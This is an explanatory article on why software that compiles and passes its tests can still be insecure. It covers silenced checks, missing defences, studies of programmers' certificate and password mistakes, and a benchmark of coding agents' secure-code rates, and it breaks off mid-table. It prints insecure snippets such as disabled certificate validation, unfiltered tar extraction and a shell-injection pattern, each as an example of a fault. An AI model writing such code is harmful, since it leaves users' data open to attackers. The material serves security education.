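# Code that compiles but is not correct: programmers' habits and the security review of AI-written software

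## What a successful compile or test run proves, and what it leaves open

Programmers find most of their mistakes because the code will not compile, a test fails, or the program crashes. Many security flaws cause none of these errors. The program does what its users want, but it also lets outsiders do things they should not be able to do. A programmer who stops when the last error disappears will leave such flaws in place, and so will a language model that retries until its code runs.

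A *check* is anything that can automatically reject code, such as a compiler, type checker, linter, test suite or build script. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, has more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, most of which describe a weakness in a system that someone could exploit or trigger.

Language models began to write code for a wide public in 2021. GitHub's Copilot started out that year as a kind of autocomplete for programmers, as Ji, Jun and colleagues recount in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (2024). A *coding agent* is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results in a loop, so when a check fails, it tries again. Examples include Codex, OpenHands and Claude Code, which Patir, Guo and colleagues tested in *DualGauge* (2025). In careful teams, the agent submits its work as a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that someone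 reviews before merging it. *Vibe coding* skips that review, and a person tells a model what the software should do and accepts the code with little or no reading. Only the checks can then keep a mistake out of the finished product, so it matters a good deal what they can catch.

### What each check establishes

A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can run, and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. How much a successful compile proves depends on those rules. Rust has unusually strict ones. ANSSI's *Language guarantees*, part of the French cybersecurity agency's guide to Rust, lists what a programmer gets by staying within the safe part of the language: no overflow of a memory buffer, no use of memory that the program has already freed, no reading of an address while another part of the program writes to it. Attackers have exploited such faults in C programs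 for decades, so this is a real gain. But the Rust documentation is frank about the remainder. It classes deadlocks, memory leaks and integer overflow as "safe", and the last item on the same list is "Delete the production database". The following line compiles:

`std::fs::remove_dir_all("/var/lib/postgresql")?;`

A program may have to follow rules that no compiler can check. Rust's *Behavior not considered unsafe* gives the example of a program that defines its own test of equality. Equal values must then have equal hashes (the short codes a program uses to look things up), but nothing enforces this at compile time or while the program runs.

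A type checker works out, without running the program, whether each value is of the kind that the surrounding code expects: a number where the code does arithmetic, text where it prints a name. Programmers can overrule it. TypeScript's *Soundness* page offers this line, which passes:

`const usersAge = ("23" as any) as number;`

The age is text labelled as a number, so adding one to it gives "231". Python's type checker, mypy, has a wider gap because by default it skips any function without type annotations. Its *Getting started* page warns that a first run on existing code will probably report little or nothing, so a clean result there is almost no evidence about the code. When code passes in strict mode, type errors at run time are very rare unless someone deliberately circumvents the tool.

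Linters compare source code with a list of suspicious patterns, and a clean run shows only that none of the active rules matched. In July 2026 Astral, the company behind the Python linter Ruff, raised the number of rules that are on by default from 59 to 413, out of 968. In *Ruff v0.16.0*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described how his automated builds all began to fail after picking up the new version, because code that had passed under the old defaults did not pass under the new ones. No general rule will catch `total = price - tax` in a shop's program that should have added the tax, since the same line could be correct in another program.

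A functional test suite comes closer to the purpose of the program. It runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the ones its author expected. A function that decides whether a year is a leap year might consist of this:

`return year % 4 == 0`

It gives the right answer for 2000, 2023 and 2024, so a suite with those three cases passes. It is wrong for 2100.

Continuous integration runs all these checks on a server whenever someone commits a change. NIST, in its guidance on how developers should verify software, recommends automated tests because they run consistently and can run on every commit. A green build therefore shows that nobody forgot the checks. It shows nothing about matters that the checks do not cover, and the build script is itself code that can be wrong. One line is enough:

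`pytest || true`

The first command runs the Python tests. If they fail, the second command runs and always succeeds, so the build passes either way.

### "For these inputs" and "for all inputs"

Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years, so an engineer who treats the multiplier as a black box can test only a negligible fraction of them. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* rightly adds that tests do prove the absence of bugs for the inputs tested, and that where the possible inputs are few, one can test them all.

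A passing test suite proves that the program behaves correctly on the inputs tested, but a security property must hold for every input. No input from an attacker should be able to make the program leak a file, run a command or overwrite data.

Ordinary function, like security, depends on how a program handles every possible input. Dijkstra's multiplier, for example, had to be right for every pair of numbers. The difference is who chooses the inputs. A good tester can guess roughly what ordinary users will enter, and a bug that occurs once in a billion cases may never affect them. An attacker, however, searches for such cases and needs to find only one.

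*Toward Secure Code Generation* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Python function that takes a directory's path and returns the names of the files in it. The insecure version puts the path after `ls` and sends the resulting text to the operating system's command shell. The shell treats a semicolon as the end of one command and the start of the next, so if the "path" is `photos; rm -rf ~`, the function lists a folder and then deletes the user's home directory. The secure version first confirms that the directory exists, then passes the path to `ls` as a separate argument, which no shell interprets. Both versions return the correct file names for every real directory with an ordinary name.

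A test that compares outputs may miss unsafe behavior even when it includes a hostile input. Patir and colleagues show two programs that receive a forbidden file path. Both return nothing and exit normally, so a functional test, which checks only what a program returns, does not distinguish them. A record of their execution shows that one rejected the path, while the other tried to open the file and failed. The attempt might have succeeded in an environment where the file existed.

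The closest that testing comes to showing that a program is secure is the *negative test*, which sends hostile or forbidden input and passes only if the program refuses it. Negative tests are well worth having, but they show only that the program withstands the attacks their author thought of. Most suites contain few of them. Wang and colleagues found an average of 7.2 functional tests per problem and no security tests in HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that developers of language models have long used to measure their progress. Ji and colleagues worried that benchmarks of this kind would lead developers to put function ahead of security when they train models. Their concern has some basis, since 29.2% of the working code samples in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) failed the security tests.

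Dijkstra's solution was to reason from a mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. For security, this means reading the code. Suppose that every file a program writes passes through a single function, and that this function rejects any path outside one folder. A reader who has confirmed both facts knows something about how the program handles inputs that nobody has tried. Checking such facts is the purpose of a *security review*. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes guidance on software security, defines it in *CRV2 Introduction* as an audit of source code to verify that the right protections are present, work as intended and are invoked everywhere they should be. *PW.7*, a practice in NIST's framework for secure software development, distinguishes code review, in which a person reads the code, from code analysis, in which tools look for problems. A tool that searches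 source code for faults without running it is a *static analyser*. Linters and type checkers are simple examples.

### Silenced checks and missing defences

Code that passes its checks and is still insecure tends to have got there by one of two routes.

A *silenced check* is an edit that hides a reported error without fixing its cause. The `|| true` in the build script is an example. The pair of type assertions that turned the text "23" into a number is another, if a programmer added them to get rid of a type error.

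A *missing defence* is a protection that the code needs but that no check or stated requirement covers. The function that lists a directory lacks one. The person who requested it asked for file names and got them, and there was never an error to silence. A missing defence is therefore harder to see than a silenced check, which leaves some text in the code or in a tool's settings. A reader will notice a missing defence only by knowing what ought to be there.

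### An archive service with three faults

Both kinds can occur within a few lines of code. For example, a web application might let customers import a design theme by pasting a link to it. The application, which runs on Python 3.11, fetches the archive at that address and unpacks it into a folder.

```python
import io
import tarfile

import requests

def fetch_and_unpack(url: str, target: str) -> list[str]:
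    response = requests.get(url, timeout=30, verify=False)
    response.raise_for_status()
    with tarfile.open(fileobj=io.BytesIO(response.content)) as archive:
        archive.extractall(target)
        return archive.getnames()
```

Python compiles this code, and the types are correct. A linter also passes it, but only with its security rules turned off. The functional test fetches a small archive from the team's test server and checks that the expected file appears in the target folder. The test first failed with a certificate error because no recognised authority had signed the server's certificate. The programmer added `verify=False`, and the test has passed since.

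That edit is the first fault. *Certificate validation* is how a program confirms that it is talking to the server it intended, and `verify=False` turns it off for every customer's download as well as for the test. Anyone who controls part of the network in between can then pose as the server and substitute another archive. Astral's *request-with-no-cert-validation (S501)* rule warns against this "man in the middle" attack. According to GitHub's *Request without certificate validation* page, the `requests` library validates certificates unless the code explicitly tells it not to, so somebody had to write this fault in.

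The second fault is in `extractall`. Each entry in an archive carries its own file name, and a name such as `../../app/settings.py` leads out of the target folder, so a hostile archive can overwrite the application's own files. According to Python's *tarfile* documentation, versions before 3.14 treated archives as fully trusted by default. From 3.14 on, the default filter blocks such entries, and a programmer would have to write `filter="fully_trusted"` to get the old behaviour back. On Python 3.11, a call that sets no filter has no such protection. The opening post of *Policies for tarfile.extractall, a.k.a. fixing CVE-2007-4559*, a discussion among Python's developers about this flaw, remarks that the call "looks benign in a code review". The filter was designed to stop this attack, but OSV's *PSF-2025-9* (2025), a public security advisory, reports that some archives could write outside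 the folder even with `filter="data"`, the setting that is now the default.

The third fault is also a missing defence. The customer chooses the address, but the service sends the request from inside the company's network, where it can reach machines that the customer cannot. This flaw, which lets an outsider choose where a server sends requests, is called *server-side request forgery*. The annotation `url: str` does not prevent it, because the address of an internal administration page is also a string.

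## What programmers do when an error blocks them, and what they omit when none does

The programmer of the archive service got past a certificate error by adding `verify=False`. Mailing lists, forums and published apps contain many such edits by real programmers. There is less record of missing defences, because nobody asks for help with an error that never appeared. Much of the evidence about them comes from experiments in which researchers had people write a small program and checked what they had left out.

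### The random number generator that refused to start

An encryption key protects nothing if an attacker can guess it, so programs make keys from random numbers. They usually get these numbers from a generator, a procedure that turns a short input, the *seed*, into a long stream of numbers that look random. The procedure isn't secret, so anyone who knows the seed can run it again and get the same keys.

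OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, left it to each application to supply the seed. Its early versions would produce keys even if the application had supplied little or nothing. Version 0.9.5 added a simple test of whether the generator had received any random input, and reported an error if it had not. In 2002 Gutmann, in *Lessons Learned in Implementing and Deploying Crypto Software*, described what happened next. Applications that had seemed fine stopped working after the upgrade. Error reports flooded in to OpenSSL's developers, along with suggestions for getting the applications to run again:

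| Suggested fix | Why the keys stay guessable |
|---|---|
| Seed with a constant string, such as "0123456789ABCDEF0" | Every copy of the program has the same seed, and anyone can read it in the code or in the advice |
| Seed with bytes from `rand()`, the C language's ordinary generator | `rand()` itself starts from one small number, often the time, so an attacker can try the candidates |
| Seed with the public values of a key, then generate its private half | The owner publishes those values |
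| Seed with the program's own executable file | Everyone with the same version has the same file |
| Seed with `/etc/passwd`, the list of user accounts | Every user of the machine can read the file, and it seldom changes |
| Seed with the system log | Anyone who can read the log has the seed, and much of its text is predictable |
| Seed with a hash of the files in the current directory | The same files always give the same hash |
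| Seed with a dummy file of "random" data | Whoever copies the file has the seed |
| Seed the generator with its own unseeded output | Output that contains no secret adds none |
| Go back to version 0.9.4, or remove the test | The generator runs on little or nothing, as it did before |

The last two suggestions came from the same person, who first recommended the older version and then, after others explained why that was a bad idea, proposed seeding the generator with its own output. Later versions of OpenSSL could read random data from a device that some operating systems provide, and somebody worked out how to make the library read an ordinary disk file instead. OpenSSL's developers added an entry about the error to their list of frequently asked questions, and when that did not seem to be enough, they put the entry's address in the error message.

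One of OpenSSL's test programs used the seed "string to make the random number generator think it has entropy" (*entropy* here means unpredictability). The string became so popular with users that Gutmann thought it would be a good first guess for anyone attacking an application built on a later version of OpenSSL.

Most of these fixes made the error go away, but the test could check only that some input had arrived, not that an outsider would be unable to predict it. Before version 0.9.5, these applications lacked the defence of a good seed. The new test turned that omission into an error, which many programmers then silenced. Their keys were no stronger than before, but their code now contained a line that looked like proper seeding, which made the fault harder for a reviewer to notice.

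Gutmann's collection shows what programmers will try but doesn't show how many of them try it. He gives no counts, and people who seeded the generator properly had no reason to write to a mailing list about it.

### An error code that nobody read

A program can also report an error without stopping, and then a programmer does not even need to silence it. Gutmann tells of a product that encrypted each message with a secret key and used RSA, a public-key method, to encrypt that key so that it could travel with the message. In outline (the function names are invented), the sender's code did this:

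```c
rsa_encrypt(message_key, params);        /* fails and returns an error code */
send_message(message_key, ciphertext);   /* the key is still readable */
```

The RSA function that should have encrypted the message key failed because its parameters were slightly wrong, and it returned an error code identifying the problem. The programmer believed the function could never fail and did not check for errors, so the key was sent unencrypted. The receiver's decryption function failed in the same way and left the key unchanged, so the key still decrypted the message. Testers had examined the output before release and found that it was in the right format and the message was properly encrypted. Eventually one of them noticed that a few bytes near the start were the same in every message, which exposed the error.

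A test that encrypts a message, sends it, decrypts it and compares the result with the original would pass here, as it would for any program whose two ends contain the same mistake. A reviewer looking for suspicious edits would not find one either, because in many languages a caller can ignore a return code without writing any code.

### Making the exception "go away"

Certificate validation causes a lot of errors during development, because test servers often have *self-signed* certificates. The owner of such a server has signed its certificate personally instead of getting one from a recognised authority. It costs nothing, and anyone can make one in any name, so a program that validates certificates will reject it. On Android, a programmer could get rid of the resulting exception with an empty method:

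```java
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String authType) {
}
```

The method is supposed to reject a bad certificate by throwing an exception. An empty method never throws one, so the app accepts every certificate.

To find out why programmers wrote such code, Fahl, Harbach and colleagues attacked real apps and studied the people who had made them (*Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World*, 2013). SSL, now called TLS, is the protocol behind `https` addresses. In an earlier study of 13,500 popular free Android apps, the group had found 1,074 with code that accepted either any certificate or a certificate issued for any hostname, even another server's. These apps were only potentially vulnerable, since an app may contain code that it never uses, but those with a confirmed flaw together had between 40 million and 185 million users.

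Fahl and colleagues installed 1,009 of the most popular free iPhone apps and intercepted the phone's internet traffic using a false certificate. Of the 697 apps they saw use SSL, 98 (14%) exposed sensitive data such as passwords, emails or bank details. The Android figure is 8%, but the two are not comparable because the Android study counted suspicious code in all apps, while the iPhone study counted successful attacks on apps that used SSL. Apple analysed the code of every app before admitting it to its store, but this evidently did not keep the flaw out.

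The researchers also read Stack Overflow, a programming forum. People asked how to work with self-signed certificates, or how to make `javax.net.ssl.SSLException` "go away". The answers mostly explained how to turn off certificate validation or the hostname check, and did not mention the danger. These threads had more than 30,000 views. Searches for *pinning*, a stricter technique in which an app accepts only certificates its developer has listed, found three threads with fewer than 600 views in total.

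Fahl and colleagues then wrote to the 78 developers of 82 vulnerable apps. Half of them replied and 14 agreed to an interview. Five had turned off validation because their test server used a self-signed certificate, and had forgotten to turn it back on before release. Others had wanted to avoid paying for a certificate, or had customers who used self-signed ones. One had noticed "problems with the SSL certificate" in one of the company's first mobile apps and used the first working solution they found on the internet. Two iPhone developers had vulnerable apps because their frameworks, not their own code, had turned validation off. One of these developers had trusted the library because so many people used it.

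One developer did run a test after hearing from the researchers. He sent his phone's traffic through his laptop, inspected it with the network tool Wireshark, found it properly encrypted and concluded that there was no problem. His test showed that an eavesdropper without the key could not read the traffic, but it did not check whether the app would accept an attacker's certificate. An app that accepts any certificate will agree on a key with an attacker who poses as the server, and the traffic between them will also be properly encrypted.

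The researchers described the flaw to all 78 developers and advised them to fix it soon. Three months later, 51 had not done so, 21 had, and six apps were no longer available. Nine of the 21 repaired apps came from developers whom the researchers had helped directly. Even developers who tried to fix the flaw sometimes got it wrong. The makers of an online banking app needed two attempts, although the researchers had sent them the necessary code. Another developer added a hostname check but still accepted self-signed certificates. The check achieved nothing because an attacker can put any name on a self-signed certificate.

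These 14 people volunteered to discuss a mistake, while others declined, often because of their legal departments. Their accounts can therefore show what reasons exist, but not which is most common.

### PayPal's repair

A programmer who knows about the fault and wants to correct it can still fail. For *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (2012), Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues tested non-browser software by diverting its connections to their own server. The server presented a self-signed certificate with the right name, a self-signed one with a wrong name, and a genuine one for a different domain. Programs that should have refused the connection sent confidential data instead. They included Chase's Android banking app, an Amazon library for managing cloud servers, and the kits that Amazon and PayPal gave online shops for sending them customers' payment details.

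PayPal's kit for the PHP language used cURL, a library for fetching data from servers, which had two settings for certificates. `VERIFYPEER` was a matter of true or false: should cURL confirm that a recognised authority stands behind the certificate? `VERIFYHOST` looked similar but took a number. With 2, the default, cURL compared the name in the certificate with the name of the server. With 1, it confirmed only that the certificate contained a name. An early version of PayPal's kit had set both to `FALSE`. The version of 27 April 2012 was meant to put this right:

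```php
curl_setopt($ch, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER, TRUE);
curl_setopt($ch, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST, TRUE);
```

The second `TRUE` silently became 1, so cURL still did not compare the names. The repair made an attack somewhat harder because a self-signed certificate would no longer work, but an attacker could still use a genuine certificate for their own domain. Amazon's payment kit contained the same mistake. If its programmers had left out the second line, cURL's default would have protected their customers.

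Both kits connected to the right server whether the settings were on, off or half on. Only a test with a wrong certificate could have revealed the difference between these settings. Georgiev and colleagues thought that proper unit tests during development should have caught most of the faults they found, but they mainly blamed the "terrible design" of the libraries, which gave programmers low-level options and return values to handle instead of a secure connection. GnuTLS, another library, reported some failed validations with a negative number and others with zero plus a separate status code. The text browser Lynx checked only for the negative number, so it accepted certificates from untrusted authorities.

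The study covers programs chosen for their importance and variety, so its results do not give a failure rate for software in general. But the list is long and includes large companies, so amateurs are not the only ones who make this mistake.

### How professionals judge a certificate error

Some of the developers Fahl and colleagues interviewed seem to have seen certificate errors as a formality. In *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?*, Ukrop, Kraus and Matyas (2020) asked how far other people in the trade share that view. At an industry conference in 2018, they gave 75 attendees a small program that connected to five servers and printed the result of certificate validation. Participants could investigate for as long as they liked, then rated their trust in each connection from 0 (outright untrustworthy) to 6 (good enough for their own bank).

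A certificate with no fault scored 5.5 on average, and one for "facesbook" instead of Facebook scored 0.7. A self-signed certificate scored 1.9, slightly less than the 2.4 for one that had expired a week earlier. The researchers thought 1.9 was too high, because the expired certificate had been valid proof of the server's identity until the previous week, whereas the self-signed one never had been. In the interviews, 21 of 67 people said that anyone can make a self-signed certificate, but only eight said that one might be a sign of an attack. Ten thought such certificates were acceptable for testing or internal use, and several of the faulty apps had begun with that kind of use.

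Ukrop and colleagues found that participants' years in the industry, formal education, familiarity with the tools and self-assessed knowledge of security did not predict their ratings better than chance for any of the five certificates. But clearer error messages and documentation, which some participants received, improved both understanding and judgement.

These participants' only task was to examine certificates. A programmer at work usually runs into the error while trying to finish something else by a deadline, and is unlikely to be more suspicious than they were.

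### Passwords that nobody asked to protect

Gutmann describes a missing defence in a VPN, a product that encrypts the traffic between two networks. The vendor chose the simplest mode of encryption, which works only on whole blocks of data, and sent any bytes left over at the end of a packet unencrypted. The traffic arrived and the product worked. But when people log in to a remote machine, their computers often send the name and password one character at a time, and a single character can easily be left over and sent unencrypted.

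Researchers have studied this more systematically through password storage. A website that keeps its users' passwords as readable text will lose all of them to anyone who steals the database. It should instead store a *hash* of each password, the output of a function that is impractical to reverse, and compare hashes when a user logs in. It should add a random value, a *salt*, to each password before hashing, so that an attacker cannot use one prepared table of hashes against every user. The function should also be slow, because a thief will try millions of guesses. The functions bcrypt and PBKDF2 repeat their calculation many times for this reason, while the older MD5 is very fast. Registration and login work equally well without these protections.

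For *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues at the University of Bonn gave 20 computer science students a day to write the registration code for a social network. They told ten students to store the passwords securely and told the other ten that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks. Half of each group used Spring, a framework with a built-in tool for hashing passwords, and half used JSF, which had none. The researchers awarded up to seven points for security and counted a score of six as secure.

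All ten students without the instruction stored the passwords as plain text. Of the ten with it, three did not hash the passwords, and one of them explained, "I'm lazy." The other seven at least hashed them, and four reached six points.

Ignorance cannot explain this difference. In the interviews, nine of the ten students who had not protected the passwords had at least a basic understanding of hashing, and several could explain it in detail. "I didn't notice that, I should store password securely," one said. In a pilot round, some students who had finished went back and added secure storage to their code after seeing questions about it in a questionnaire. Other students expected that in a real company a supervisor or a security expert would have asked for it.

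The original sample had only ten students in each group, all from one university, so *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018) added 20 more students, bringing each group to 20. Of the 20 who worked without the instruction, two attempted a secure solution, but both gave up and submitted an insecure one. Of the 20 who received the instruction, 14 attempted a secure solution. However, all the students knew they were in a study, and 15 of the 28 whose solutions had no security said they would have done better for a real employer.

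### When the client objected

To test that excuse, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019). They hired 43 programmers on Freelancer.com for €100 or €200 to finish the registration code of a site for sports photos. About half of the job descriptions asked for secure password storage. One freelancer guessed that the job was part of a study, so the researchers excluded him from the statistics, leaving 21 in each group.

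| First version handed in | Not asked for security | Asked for security |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | 21 | 21 |
| Used any form of hashing | 4 | 13 |
| Reached six of seven points | 2 | 5 |

The paper calls the second row "secure", a lenient label because the row includes unsalted MD5. On that measure, the difference between the groups is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. The paper's best estimate is that asking multiplied the odds of a secure first version by 6.6, though the data are compatible with anything from 1.4 to 37. People who thought they were working for a real company also tended to leave the passwords unprotected unless someone asked, which contradicts the students' excuse.

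When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords as plain text, the researchers pointed this out and asked for secure storage. Of the 18 freelancers who received this request, 15 had not been asked for secure storage at the start. The researchers had decided to accept anything that looked hashed, as a client with little knowledge of security would.

Six of the 18 responded by storing the passwords in a form that can be reversed. Three encrypted them with a key, so a thief who also gets the program can decrypt them all. The other three used Base64, which writes data in a limited set of characters and does not encrypt it. It turns `hunter2` into `aHVudGVyMg==`, and any programming language can turn it back in one line. One of these three explained that he had "encrypted it so the clear password is not visible". Eight more used a fast hash with no salt. Only four reached six points.

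The client's complaint had worked much like an error message. All 18 made it go away, but 14 did so without giving the passwords the protection they needed. The weaker methods did not save much time. One freelancer added Base64 in six minutes and another added MD5 in ten, calling it "a piece of cake", while a third added bcrypt, with a proper salt, in four.

The same researchers later repeated the experiment with developers employed by companies. Their summary, *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022), reports that these developers chose better protection than the students and freelancers had. The absolute numbers from students are therefore a poor guide to what a professional team will produce. As in every group so far, though, the company developers' results depended on whether the task mentioned security.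 Freelancers who knew they were in a study behaved much like those who did not.

The same pattern has appeared among reviewers. The researchers asked 44 freelancers to review working code that stored passwords insecurely. The reviewers' security awareness, and the effect of mentioning security to them, resembled what the programming studies had found. A reviewer asked only for "a review" may therefore overlook the same defence that the programmer left out.

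### Code copied from Stack Overflow

Programmers can introduce both kinds of fault by copying code. If they copy a forum answer that switches off certificate validation, they disable that check in their own program. An answer that shows how to fill a database table with user accounts may include none of the protections the table needs. In an experiment by Acar and colleagues, which Naiakshina and colleagues summarise, programmers wrote less secure Android code when the researchers assigned them Stack Overflow as their source of information.

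Copying code can also help security. Every student in the Bonn experiments who stored passwords securely had copied the code for it. Among the freelancers, Naiakshina and colleagues traced 16 solutions to sources on the internet. Seven of these used bcrypt or PBKDF2, seven used a fast hash, and two used reversible encryption. Whether copied code is secure depends on which answer the programmer finds, and on whether the programmer was looking for security in the first place.

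Published figures for how much of the code on Stack Overflow is insecure vary with when the data was collected. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, found 42 studies of the security of code on the site and repeated six of them with newer data. Four gave significantly different results. In one study, the share of Python questions with at least one insecure answer fell from 18.1% in 2018 to 4.9% with data from 2022. In C and C++, the number of snippets with a known type of weakness rose from 11,748 to 30,254, while the number of snippets examined grew by only 30%. The two studies of cryptography in Java gave stable results, perhaps because few users of the site know enough to spot and correct such mistakes.

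Some of this change may not come from Stack Overflow itself. For C and C++, Jallow and Bugiel used a newer version of the static analyser as well as newer data, so part of the increase may be faults that the old version would have missed. They also re-ran a program that detects insecure snippets and found that 11% of its alarms were correct, compared with the 91% originally reported. They attribute the drop to how code on the site had evolved, but they also had to fix bugs in the program and could not reproduce its original counts on the original data.

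These are studies of what people post. A snippet may stay on the site for years without anyone using it, and programs may still contain the first version of a snippet that its author has since corrected. For a reviewer, the percentages matter less than the fact that neither a snippet's popularity nor its having worked for someone else is evidence that it is safe.

### Carelessness, ignorance or tools that invite the mistake

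The simplest explanation for all this is that programmers are careless, and some plainly are. Besides the student who called himself lazy, a freelancer knew that Base64 was the wrong technique and submitted it anyway. The 51 developers who left a reported flaw in their apps for three months also look careless, though nobody knows how many of them had read the message.

Fahl and colleagues nevertheless reject carelessness as the main cause. The faulty Android apps in their earlier study came from large corporations and security specialists as well as hobbyists. Ten of the 14 developers they interviewed accepted help, seven of those adopted pinning, and only one of the 14 thought the matter was not very serious. The freelancers' apparent carelessness may partly have been a calculation about pay. When the job description asked for security, 11 of 31 accepted €100 and 14 of 20 accepted €200.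 One who had left security out asked for another €20 to add it.

Missing knowledge explains more cases, including the developer with Wireshark, the people who mistook Base64 for encryption, and the freelancer who called MD5 "almost impossible to compromise". But it is neither necessary nor sufficient for insecure code. Most of the students who stored passwords as plain text knew what hashing was. One student in the other group could not explain hashing or salting correctly but still scored six points, because he used the tool that came with Spring.

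That student is a small piece of evidence for the view, shared by Gutmann and Fahl, that tools determine what programmers do. Fahl and colleagues point out that Android and the iPhone both validated certificates correctly by default. Programmers got into trouble when they had a reason to depart from the default, such as a test server, because the wrong way to do it was much easier than the right one. An empty method switched off validation for every server. To trust only the test server, a programmer had to create a separate store of trusted certificates, load it and connect it to the app's network code. Pinning would have made the app safer than the default, but it also required custom code, and the developers who adopted it said they would not have known how without help.

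Gutmann compares Windows with PGP, a program for encrypting email. When people exported a certificate from Windows, the export wizard by default put their private key, which they should never give away, in the same file. Users who asked him for technical help sent him their private keys. PGP kept the public and private keys in separate files and handed out only the public one, even if the user pointed it at the wrong file, and its users did not have this problem. The comparison is informal, and Gutmann had a stake in it because he developed cryptlib, an encryption library designed to prevent such mistakes. Fahl and colleagues also proposed their own system, but Georgiev and colleagues examined different software by a different method and reached much the same diagnosis.

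Gutmann's own account also shows a limit to the argument, which is that people who want to get past a safeguard badly enough will often manage it. Users of cryptlib most often asked him how to export their private keys, which the library does not allow. When he told them it was impossible, they found a way to work within the limit or, he adds, perhaps quietly switched to a library that allowed it. Some owners of smart cards, which are built to keep the key from leaving the card, generated the key elsewhere and loaded it onto the card so they could keep a copy. One reason to copy a key was that a certificate for each additional key cost money.

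Programmers' tools are a better explanation for silenced checks than for missing defences. A programmer who faces an error will do something about it, usually something easy, so what the library makes easy matters a great deal. But without an error, the programmer may never open the documentation. Five of the Bonn students who were not told to protect the passwords were working with Spring. All five understood hashing well, and Spring had a tool that would have done it for them. When asked whether Spring had helped with security, one of them said he could not tell, because he had not looked.

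## How often AI-written code that works is insecure

Most of the Bonn students who stored passwords as plain text knew how to protect them, but nobody had asked them to. Researchers have since tested language models in the same way, by describing a program without mentioning security, letting the model write it, and running two sets of tests on the code. The *functional rate* is the share of tasks on which the code does what the description requires. The *functional-and-secure rate* is the share on which it also passes the security tests. Published functional-and-secure rates range from under 10% to more than 90%, so a reviewer needs to know how a figure was produced before relying on it.

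### 150 real flaws and a specification that leaves them out

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of these tests, contains 150 vulnerabilities from real software. Each comes with the vulnerable program, a corrected version and a working attack. Of these vulnerabilities, 115 come from the CVE list, the public register of known vulnerabilities. Five security experts built the other 35, all in Java, from flaws in their own companies' code. The collection covers seven programming languages and 24 types of weakness from the standard catalogue, the *CWE* (Common Weakness Enumeration).

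The researchers then removed three different amounts of code from each program, which made 450 tasks. In the smallest version, an agent has to rewrite only the functions that contained the flaw (a median of 94 lines). In the next, it rewrites whole files (480 lines), and in the largest, it rewrites a large part or all of the project (2,480 lines).

The agent being tested works from a specification that describes what the missing code should do but doesn't mention security. Another agent drafted each specification without seeing the fix. A second agent, running on the same model, saw the fix and rewrote any clause that required the flaw or gave away the fix. The experts then checked the result. In one task, for a service that attaches disks to a server, the specification gives the system command the service must run but not how to start it. When agents had to rewrite the whole file, four of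 six passed the command's arguments as a list. The other two built a string for the shell to interpret, the same mistake as in the directory-listing function described earlier.

The researchers grade each program with hidden tests, typically 11 functional tests and five security tests. The security tests attack the program while it runs and check what happens. Many of the tests that came with the public vulnerabilities had only searched the source code for certain words, so a program could pass by containing the right comment. The experts rewrote all of them. The researchers also pasted each repair into the vulnerable program as comments, and dropped the task if the program then passed its security tests.

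Five of the six models ran in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6-Sol ran in Codex. Each had one attempt per task, with up to 500 turns to read files, build the project and write its own tests. The agents had no human help or internet access.

### The vulnerable share of working code

| Model | Functional rate | Functional-and-secure rate | Vulnerable share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% |
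| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82% |

The last column matters most to a reviewer, who seldom sees code that doesn't work. It follows from the other two:

vulnerable share = 1 − (functional-and-secure rate ÷ functional rate)

Of Claude Fable 5's 450 solutions, 410 (91.1%) worked, but 297 of those 410 (72%) failed the security tests, so only 25.1% of all its solutions were both functional and secure. For Kimi-K3, 91.3% of solutions worked and 16.4% were both functional and secure, which means 82% of its working solutions were insecure. Kimi-K3 had the highest functional rate of the six models and the lowest functional-and-secure rate.

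DeepSeek-V4-Pro's functional-and-secure rate is seven points below Claude Fable 5's, mainly because more of its code did not work. By the formula, the vulnerable share of its working programs is close to those of GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max.

The formula works only if the second rate counts programs that are both functional and secure. A program that does nothing withstands every attack, so useless code can score well if the rate measures only security. Publications often call the joint rate "secure", so readers have to look up the definition.

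Small differences in the table mean little. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 113 tasks and GPT-5.6-Sol on 111, with one attempt per task, which is effectively a tie. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, including the team behind Qwen3.8-Max, and that model helped to write the tests and specifications. Its result was middling, so there is no sign that this gave it an advantage.

Success on one version of a task was a poor predictor of success on the others. Claude Fable 5 secured all three versions of only 18 of 150 programs, and no other model did better. Every model wrote working code less often on larger tasks, but the code was not less secure overall. GPT-5.6-Sol's functional-and-secure rate rose from 20.0% on the function tasks to 30.7% on the largest ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a small gap tends to follow the surrounding code and reproduce the original flaw,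 while one writing a whole module chooses its own design.

### Which defences go missing

The researchers sorted the flaws into eight families. These rates combine all six models:

| Family | What the code has to do | Programs | Functional-and-secure rate | Vulnerable share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Stay inside its own memory | 24 | 34.3% | 56% |
| Path and file handling | Keep file names and uploads within bounds | 24 | 24.3% | 73% |
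| Injection | Keep input from running as code or commands | 40 | 23.9% | 72% |
| Deserialisation | Refuse to create arbitrary objects from incoming data | 7 | 19.0% | 80% |
| Access control | Check who may do what | 24 | 18.3% | 80% |
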